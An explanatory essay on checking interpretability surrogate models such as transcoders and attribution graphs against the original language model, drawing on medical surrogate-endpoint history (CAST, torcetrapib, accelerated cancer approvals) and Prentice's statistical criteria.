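# Validating surrogate models before trusting conclusions drawn from them about the original network

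## Replacement models and surrogate endpoints

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Most of the networks studied are language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The computation is a long series of additions and multiplications, with no labels for what they represent. Researchers therefore often build a surrogate model, a more readable system that imitates the original network, then study the surrogate and report what they find as a fact about the original.

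Medicine used surrogate endpoints long before neural network researchers used replacement models. A trial of a new drug may measure blood pressure after a few months because counting strokes would take years. But a drug that lowers blood pressure may still fail to prevent strokes, so statisticians and regulators have developed ways to check when the substitution is safe. Much of what they learned applies to neural networks, though which parts apply depends on how researchers build the surrogate.

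### From an MLP layer to a transcoder

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, keeps a list of numbers for every token position and updates it in a series of rounds. This running list is the residual stream. Each round makes two updates: an attention layer moves information between positions, and then an MLP layer (short for "multi-layer perceptron") processes each position by itself. For one position,

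$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Inside the MLP layer, a matrix of learned weights turns the list into a larger set of intermediate numbers, called neurons. A simple nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix turns the result back into a list that the network adds to the stream. Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

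A transcoder is an attempt to undo the spreading. It is a wide, sparsely active layer that researchers train to predict the output of one MLP layer from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed without exploring, and defined it in two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

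Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each feature, and a feature's activation is high when the input lines up with its row. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which switches those features off. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column for each feature. The transcoder's output is the sum of these columns, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. There are far more features than entries in the input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to study the Qwen-3 family of language models.

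Training leaves the original network untouched and adjusts the transcoder to make this quantity small:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which sums the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Raising the constant $\lambda_1$ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

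When this works, a feature stands for something a person can recognise. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature that responded most to the endings of mainly Polish surnames, such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". In a blind comparison with a rival method, they also saw a readable pattern in 41 of 50 random features from a transcoder on a larger model. But the training loss does not reward readability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, a similar method that reconstructs a layer's activations from themselves, and it applies equally to transcoders. People label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. The loss also does not reward reaching the output by the same route as the original network, because it compares only outputs.

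Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use a larger variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write it as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

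where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, and JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that keeps a feature at zero until its input passes a threshold. Each feature now has a separate decoder for every layer it contributes to. The loss has the same two parts, summed over all layers:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

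Because the tanh function levels off, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly each one fires. A cross-layer design gives a simpler picture, since one feature can replace similar features repeated in several layers. However, it takes more training and memory, and its parts are arranged in a way not found in the original network. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had up to 30 million features.

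### The replacement model and its local version

To turn transcoders into a working surrogate, researchers replace the output of every MLP layer in the original network with the transcoders' reconstruction, while attention runs as usual. The resulting replacement model can process any prompt, but it performs noticeably worse than the original. Small reconstruction errors in early layers change the input to later ones, where the transcoders receive activations unlike those they were trained on, and the errors compound. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts.

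For close study of a single prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. It starts from a run of the original network on that prompt and makes two changes to the replacement model. It freezes the attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) and the denominators that the network uses to normalise its activations, so that both keep the values they had in the original run. And it adds an error term to each reconstructed MLP output:

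$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}.$$

Every output on that prompt now matches the original exactly. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, describes the same procedure as a set of substitutions "none of which changes its output on this input".

The exact match follows from the arithmetic and would hold even for a worthless transcoder, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. If every feature stayed at zero, the error terms would carry nearly everything the MLP layers did. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple curve that touches a complicated one at a chosen point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The replacement model and the original may behave differently if the prompt changes or something inside them is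 disturbed. The surrogate's mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the two respond alike to such disturbances.

### Reading an attribution graph

When attention patterns and normalisation are frozen and features replace the MLP layers' nonlinear neurons, each feature has a linear influence on the input to another. Researchers can calculate that influence by multiplication and draw the computation as an attribution graph, a map of what contributed to what.

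In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph for this prompt has four sorts of node: the input tokens, the active features, the error terms (which appear as error nodes) and the candidate next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

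$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. For two features in single-layer transcoders at the same position, joined directly through the residual stream, that strength is the dot product of the source's decoder column and the target's encoder row. Where attention carries the signal from one position to another, the frozen attention pattern enters the product as well. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge is worth 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 3 and an error node adds 1, the total is 6, and Texas supplied a third of it.

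Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A person then groups similar features and names the groups. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas towards Austin. By design, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph cannot show where their content came from. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why.

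All of this describes the local replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues call their graphs hypotheses about the original network, and they tested this one with an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's internals or its input. They took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The original network then output "Sacramento". For the simpler single-layer case, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes changing the feature activations from $z$ to the desired $z'$, computing $\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, and adding $\Delta$ to the output of the original MLP layer while the original network runs, so the result is the original network's output even though the features come from the transcoder.

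### The correspondence with medicine

The true endpoint of a drug trial is the outcome that matters. It concerns "how patients feel, function, or survive", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, a policy proposal on drug approval, puts it. A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in its place. EUPATI's *Surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry for patients, gives the example of blood pressure. High blood pressure raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but a patient may not care about the reading itself. Drug developers like surrogate endpoints because each extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, as estimated in the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025).

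A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure two effects. The surrogate effect is the difference in blood pressure between treated and untreated patients, and the true effect is the difference in their rates of stroke. The surrogate effect is meant to predict the true effect, but it may not. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a treatment may even improve the surrogate while harming the patient.

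Several people have carried this vocabulary into AI. The Surrogate Science Project, which promotes the study of proxies across medicine, economics and computing, counts among its problems the question of whether a model's written reasoning is a faithful proxy for its internal computation. The most developed version comes from Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. He asks when a company may release a change to an AI product because it scored well on an offline test, without first trying it on users. Each change to the product plays the part of a clinical trial, the test score is the surrogate, and the users' behaviour is the true endpoint. His surrogate is a test score and not a second network, but the same scheme fits a replacement model with little forcing:

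| In medicine | With a replacement model | In the Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Intervention | Suppress "Texas", activate "California" |
| Surrogate effect | The change the replacement model predicts | "Austin" becomes less likely, "Sacramento" more |
| True effect | The change in the original network | The original outputs "Sacramento" |
| Trial | A family of prompts and interventions | State swaps across many prompts about cities |

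The last row needs care. A clinical trial averages over many patients and produces one pair of numbers, an effect on the surrogate and an effect on the outcome. Its counterpart is a batch of related prompts with one kind of intervention, which also yields one pair. The Sacramento result is closer to a single patient who got better. Schultzberg adds that even one complete pair cannot distinguish a stable relationship from the peculiarities of that case, so judging the surrogate requires many pairs.

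### Where the comparison breaks

Blood pressure, a surrogate endpoint for stroke, is measured in the same body in which the stroke would occur. A replacement model is a separate system, with its own parts, built to resemble the original network. In that respect it is more like a laboratory mouse than a blood pressure reading. Šekrst and Geld similarly compare replacement models to model organisms, which biologists study to learn about other organisms. The inference depends on similarity, which they think people often question but seldom test.

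The comparison with a mouse is also imperfect. On a given prompt, researchers compute the activations of a local replacement model's features from the original network's residual stream, so the statement "the Texas feature is active here" is rather like a blood test on the actual patient. But the edges between features belong to the replacement model, and so does any prediction about what happens when someone suppresses a feature. A blood pressure drug can prevent fewer strokes than expected because strokes also have causes that blood pressure doesn't capture. A replacement model can likewise miss causes of the original network's behavior, and its graph can also show a pathway that doesn't exist in the original.

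The difficulty of measuring the true endpoint differs even more. According to *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), the early statistical work on surrogates started from trials in which measuring the true endpoint was "unduly invasive, uncomfortable or expensive". Running a language model on a prompt is none of these, and a researcher can test the original network thousands of times in an afternoon. A doctor also cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *A Distributionally Robust Framework* notes that common measures of surrogacy may rely on assumptions about how those two outcomes are related, which trial data cannot verify. In a network, a researcher can observe both outcomes by running the same prompt with and without the intervention.

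Doctors use a surrogate because the true endpoint is slow to arrive, whereas interpretability researchers use one because the original network, though easy to run, is hard to read. Without a readable version, they wouldn't know which of its millions of possible internal changes to try. The scarce resource is human attention, and Šekrst and Geld observe that the Dallas graph took a great deal of manual work for one prompt. Since the original is easy to run, researchers have little excuse for testing an ordinary claim about an ordinary prompt only on the surrogate.

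The exception is a claim about something rare, unforeseen or supposedly impossible. Suppose a network misbehaves on one prompt in a million. Ten thousand randomly chosen tests would miss the fault about 99 times in 100. If the trigger is a situation nobody has thought of, running more of the familiar tests won't help. A developer who wants to claim that a failure never happens is in the same position as the drug company that cannot wait twenty years to count deaths, and is similarly tempted to rely on the surrogate for the answer.

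### Five kinds of conclusion

How much checking a surrogate needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate model for answering a chosen set of causal questions. Among the common failures it lists is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they then claimed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, from the claim that activations carry certain information up to the claim that an account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Five kinds of conclusion drawn from replacement models are worth distinguishing.

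To support a claim about outputs, such as "The replacement model answers questions about state capitals as the original does," it is enough to compare the two models' answers on a stated set of prompts. The comparison must use the replacement model without error terms, because the local version includes them and so matches the original by construction.

A claim that **a feature is present**, such as "the original represents Texas while it processes this prompt," requires evidence that the information can be recovered from the original's activations better than from a suitable control. The control is needed because a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off the activations) can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe on a language model with random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative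 with better than trivial accuracy. Even a sound result shows only that the information is available, and leaves open whether the network uses it.

To support a causal claim such as "the original outputs Austin because it first represents Texas", researchers need to intervene on the original network and measure a change in its behaviour, which should match the graph's prediction. The Sacramento swap is evidence of this kind. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because large networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same output, and when one is blocked another may take over.

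If a mechanism is missing from an attribution graph, such as one for checking whether the model is being tested, that is only weak evidence that the original model lacks it. The transcoder may never have learned the relevant feature, the mechanism may sit in the error terms or the attention patterns, or pruning may have removed it from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or their transcoder had missed the plan.

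A failed probe does not show that a network lacks a feature. Shi and colleagues describe a network that stores two independent on-off features in a single number, as the difference between them. The best linear probe recovers at most half of the variance of either feature, while a simple nonlinear probe recovers nearly all of it when both features are rare. Researchers who claim that a mechanism is absent therefore need to show that their method would have found it if it were present, for instance by planting a known mechanism and testing whether the method detects it.

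A local replacement model covers one prompt, so it can't show by itself that the original network will go through the same steps on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs for particular contexts, and report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explanations that fit the known cases equally well can disagree without limit on new ones. Evidence for a claim about unfamiliar prompts therefore has to come from inputs that differ from those already studied in some stated way, such as another language, a much longer document or a user who is trying to mislead the network. That evidence supports the claim only for the kinds of difference tested.

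## Where surrogate endpoints misled drug approval, and where they worked

Regulators and doctors have made many decisions based on surrogate endpoints, and in many of these cases researchers later measured the true endpoint too. Some of the drugs improved the surrogate but killed patients. Others shrank tumours or slowed their growth without helping patients live longer. Some surrogates, however, have reliably predicted the true endpoint for decades.

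### Arrhythmia and cholesterol

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, a mild form of ventricular arrhythmia. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, their report on the trial that tested the practice. This seemed reasonable because sudden death after a heart attack is often caused by an arrhythmia, and the drugs did make the heartbeat more regular.

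The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to the registry entry in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers first gave each patient the drugs openly and kept those who responded. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths per thousand patients.

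Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. Fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so these events would not have warned doctors of the danger. The researchers never established how the drugs caused the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), advises against both drugs for patients with few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress arrhythmia at first.

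The researchers stopped testing encainide and flecainide in April 1989, 22 months after the trial began. They continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths. The error is harder to date outside the trial because suppressing these extra beats was ordinary medical practice.

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib was meant to protect the heart by raising HDL ("good") cholesterol. The case for it was that patients with low HDL have more heart trouble even when a statin has already lowered their LDL ("bad") cholesterol, as NEJM Journal Watch describes. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took the statin atorvastatin with or without torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes,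 was 25% higher in this group than in patients taking atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval, 14% to 119%).

On 1 December 2006 the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without. Pfizer announced the next day that it was ending development (Pink Sheet, 2006). People in the trial were harmed, but the drug never reached the market because Pfizer had measured the true endpoint first.

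The cause of these deaths is also unknown. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, which could have explained them, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often. The investigators also suspected a rise in the hormone aldosterone, or harm from the way the drug alters cholesterol.

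AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) quotes Edward Cliff, a physician who studies the approval of cancer drugs, as recommending looking for "multiple endpoints pointed in the right direction". Torcetrapib had two, HDL and LDL, but both measured cholesterol, so neither could reveal harm the drug caused in other ways. Similarly, a researcher may find that a replacement model has a low reconstruction loss and often predicts the right next token, but both measurements compare outputs, so neither can show whether the model computes them the way the original network does.

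### Tumour growth and tumour shrinkage

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs.

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. The surrogate in breast cancer was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which seemed a safe choice because cancer that has spread usually kills by growing. In E2100, the trial behind the approval, adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel extended median progression-free survival from about six months to about twelve. Median overall survival differed by less than two months, which could easily have been chance. In later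 trials with other chemotherapy drugs, bevacizumab delayed progression by only about one to three months, and again patients did not live longer.

The FDA approved this use on 22 February 2008 and withdrew the approval on 18 November 2011, according to FDA's *Withdrawn*, its list of withdrawn cancer approvals. The approval was arguably not wholly an error, since a patient may value extra months without tumour growth even without living longer. The withdrawal also applied only to breast cancer. The agency's companion list, FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit*, includes bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, with accelerated approval in 2009 and regular approval in 2017.

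The case of lurbinectedin, sold as Zepzelca, ended only this autumn. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had worsened after platinum chemotherapy. The supporting study had no control group and used two surrogates: the share of patients whose tumours shrank and how long the shrinkage lasted. Tumours of this kind rarely shrink without treatment, so shrinkage is good evidence that the drug has some effect.

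The first confirmatory trial, Atlantis, failed to show longer survival for lurbinectedin combined with another drug. In 2022 the FDA declined a petition to withdraw the approval, noting that Atlantis had used a lower dose and that patients had few alternatives (Fierce Pharma, *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug*). Both points were reasonable, but the decision kept the drug in use for another four years based on the original surrogate.

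The second trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 patients to lurbinectedin alone at the approved dose, a lower dose of lurbinectedin with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or a standard chemotherapy chosen by the doctor. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells the drug in the United States, reported median survival of 8.7 months with lurbinectedin alone, 10.9 with the combination and 10.7 with standard chemotherapy. The death rate with lurbinectedin alone was 19% higher than in the control group, but the confidence interval ran from 4% lower to 48% higher, so the trial did not establish either a benefit or a harm. Severe side effects of treatment were less common with lurbinectedin alone, at 35% against 64%. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026, a little over six years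 after granting it.

Jazz noted that LAGOON enrolled a broader group than the original study, including patients whose cancer had reached the brain or spinal cord, and that lurbinectedin alone did worst in these patients (median survival of 7.1 months against 10.3). This can't be the whole explanation, because patients without such spread did no better on the drug either. Jazz also noted that the control group did better than past results had led it to expect. Readers of an uncontrolled study have to compare the drug with what they expect from earlier patients, and here those expectations were too low. An impressive result from a replacement model needs a control for the same reason, such as the same analysis run with randomly chosen features.

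Lurbinectedin still has full approval for another use, as maintenance treatment alongside the immunotherapy drug atezolizumab. In the trial of this combination, it reduced the risk of death by 27% compared with atezolizumab alone. The FDA's two decisions differ because the evidence for the two uses differs.

### Why surrogates fail

The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets explained failures like these in a 1996 article, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, in terms of how the drug, the surrogate and the outcome are causally connected.

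Sometimes a surrogate endpoint accompanies a disease without causing the harm. Fever often accompanies a bacterial infection, but a drug that only lowers temperature leaves the bacteria alive. A transcoder can fail in the same way if one of its features responds to a cue that only happened to appear alongside the real cause in the training texts. Its reconstruction looks accurate until a prompt contains that cue and the real cause is absent.

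A drug can also help less than the surrogate suggests if the disease does damage by several paths and the drug blocks only the one the surrogate measures. In the Dallas example, the network reached "Austin" partly through "Texas" and partly by a shortcut. If the transcoders had captured only the path through "Texas" and left the shortcut in the error terms, a researcher would overestimate how much suppressing "Texas" changes the answer.

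Finally, a drug can have effects that the surrogate does not capture. These may be beneficial, in which case the surrogate understates the drug's benefit, or they may be lethal. The closest equivalent in a local replacement model comes from its frozen attention patterns. Suppressing a feature in the original network can change which earlier words the later attention layers draw on, and that can change the answer. The local replacement model holds those patterns fixed, so a researcher who studies only the surrogate will miss this side effect.

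In CAST and with torcetrapib, the drugs must have had effects that the surrogates did not register, because more patients died on the drug than without it. A drug that only changes a surrogate off the causal path is at worst useless, and one that blocks one of several harmful paths should still help a little. The two cancer cases are less clear. Cliff, quoted in OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer, 43% Show Confirmatory*, objects that response rates capture neither a drug's toxicity nor its benefit to the whole population of patients. Toxicity is unlikely to explain the lurbinectedin result, given the drug's milder side effects. The point about benefit fits better, since a response rate counts the patients whose tumours shrank and does not measure how long the rest lived.

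The same problem appears when the surrogate is the output of an AI model. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. One could run the model on recordings from before and after treatment and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. They show that even a model that predicts accurately can get this effect wrong. Whatever the treatment does to the risk of heart failure must also change the recording, and the model must have learned to detect that change from its training data. A drug that damages the heart in a way the recording does not pick up would appear harmless.

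Dean and colleagues say this requirement cannot be tested in their setting, because the treated patients' true outcomes are missing. When even a few of those outcomes are available, they use them to correct the estimate. CAST took 22 months to expose an effect that its surrogate did not capture. With a neural network, the true outcome is usually available, so a test may find such an effect in minutes.

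### How often the surrogate was right

Famous failures are a biased sample, so it helps to count all the decisions of one type. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad did this for the FDA's 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012. Healio's *Few cancer drugs demonstrate OS benefit at time of FDA approval* (2015) reports that 36 of them relied on surrogates. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence of Survival* reports that by August 2015, researchers had shown longer survival for 14% of the 36 and no improvement for 50%, while the effect of the rest was unknown. OncLive repeats the 14% as a figure for accelerated approvals, but only 15 of the 36 were accelerated, and the other 21 were regular approvals.

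In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 indications (one drug for one use) for more than five years each. All had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. Twenty, or 43%, had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Nineteen had not, and seven were still awaiting results. News reports gave a 57% failure rate, which counts those seven as failures. Among the 39 with results, about half had shown a benefit.

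Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, counted 90 accelerated indications from 2012 to 2020 and asked only about survival. The three counts compare as follows on that question:

| Count | Approvals covered | Longer survival | None shown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Prasad | 36 based on surrogates, 2008–2012 | 14% | 50% | 36% |
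| Liu and colleagues | 46 accelerated, 2013–2017 | 30% | 54% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 accelerated, 2012–2020 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

The rise from 14% to 30% may not mean that surrogates improved, since the studies cover different types of approval and have different follow-up periods. A drug that shows no survival benefit may still help patients, because those in the control group often receive it once their cancer progresses, which can hide its effect on survival.

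The FDA's decisions make accelerated approval look more successful than the survival results do. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced all 166 cancer indications granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 18% had been withdrawn and 20% were still pending. But only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials supporting the conversions showed longer survival. Quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 trials that reported it.

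The gap exists because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 19 rested on longer survival, 21 on delayed progression or a similar measure, and seven on tumour response. The FDA granted the remaining one, for pembrolizumab in advanced urothelial cancer (which starts in the lining of the urinary tract), even though the confirmatory trial had failed. Interpretability researchers make the same mistake if they draw a conclusion from one transcoder and confirm it only with a second transcoder trained on the same network. This shows that the two surrogates agree, but it doesn't test the conclusion on the original network.

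A large effect on the surrogate does not guarantee clinical benefit. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) covers 23 withdrawn American indications whose approval had rested on studies without a control group. Tumours shrank in 32% of patients on average, and in 66% in one study. These approvals lasted five years on average, and the longest lasted just over ten. But AACR reports that the time to withdraw a drug without clinical benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017.

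Early approval also helped patients. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, received one of the 90 treatments before its status was settled. About 45% of them got one that extends survival, and 17% got one that later left the market. The estimated gain was 76,164 years of life, 68% of it from three approvals. Patients would have lost many of those years if regulators had waited for confirmatory trials. Waiting to check a claim about a network seldom does comparable harm.

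### Surrogates that earned their place

Doctors judge HIV treatment by viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The virus causes the disease, so viral load is plausibly on the causal path. CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, once seemed plausible too. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited.

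Viral load became an accepted surrogate endpoint for HIV drugs after researchers measured it alongside illness and death in trials of several drugs. A 1997 trial, ACTG 320, compared a three-drug combination with two of the same drugs in 1,156 patients. The three-drug combination lowered viral load further, and 6% of the patients taking it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those taking two drugs. Similar results from other combinations gave regulators grounds to approve new HIV drugs based on viral load without waiting for data on deaths.

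There is even more evidence for blood pressure. In 2016, Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants. For every 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure, strokes fell by about 27% and deaths from any cause by about 13%. Blood pressure drugs work in different ways. Some make the kidneys remove salt and water, some relax the blood vessels, and some slow the heart. If the benefit had come from a side effect of one drug, it would not have appeared with the others. Before CAST, by contrast, doctors knew that patients with more extra heartbeats died more often, but had no large trial showing that suppressing those beats saved lives.

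Some good surrogates did not need such a long history. Naci and colleagues mention imatinib, which greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Imatinib blocks the single abnormal protein that drives this cancer, so the disease has fewer other ways to continue. The FDA granted accelerated approval for advanced forms of the disease in May 2001 and regular approval in December 2003. Most cancers have more complicated causes, and most behaviours of a large language model probably do too.

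Even blood pressure is a reliable surrogate only for some outcomes. In ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure treatments, researchers stopped giving patients doxazosin in 2000. It had lowered blood pressure almost as well as an older diuretic, but patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often.

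## Why a measure that predicts an outcome can still be a bad surrogate

Before CAST, doctors had not established whether a change in heartbeat caused by the drugs would lead to a matching change in deaths. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have tried to define this link between surrogate and outcome precisely and to work out how to establish it from data.

### Prentice's criteria

Write $Z$ for the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for placebo), $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true endpoint, with larger values of $S$ and $T$ being better. The first formal definition came from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. He called $S$ a surrogate for $T$ if a valid test of whether the treatment affects $S$ is also a valid test of whether it affects $T$. With $f$ for a probability distribution and a vertical bar for "given",

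$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

This concerns only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. Prentice turned the definition into conditions that researchers can check in a trial that measured both endpoints. He wrote them for death rates over time. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give a general form:

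1. $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$: the treatment affects the surrogate.
2. $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$: the treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$: the surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
4. $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$: once $S$ is known, the treatment tells nothing more about $T$.

The fourth is the decisive one. If two patients have the same blood pressure, and one takes the drug while the other does not, they must have the same risk of a stroke. To see why this matters, split the effect on $T$ by the value of $S$:

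$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS.$$

The fourth criterion removes $Z$ from the first factor. If the treatment has no effect on $S$, $Z$ also disappears from the second factor. Neither factor then depends on the treatment, so the treatment has no effect on $T$.

The reverse, that a treatment that changes $S$ also changes the outcome, holds when $S$ has only two values but can fail when it has more. Buyse and Molenberghs describe a hypothetical trial with three levels of $S$, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have a good outcome. The placebo group has 50, 300 and 150 patients at these levels, and the treated group has 150, 100 and 250. The treatment changes $S$ by moving patients from the middle level to the other two. Yet 280 of 500 patients in each group have a good outcome, because the gains and losses cancel.

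The fourth criterion is also hard to meet. Prentice considered whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. Screening would have to make no difference to the death rate, both among women without the diagnosis and among those with it. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" wide enough to include almost every dangerous tumour, which conflicts with the second, because that requires a definition narrow enough that early detection no longer helps women who have the diagnosis.

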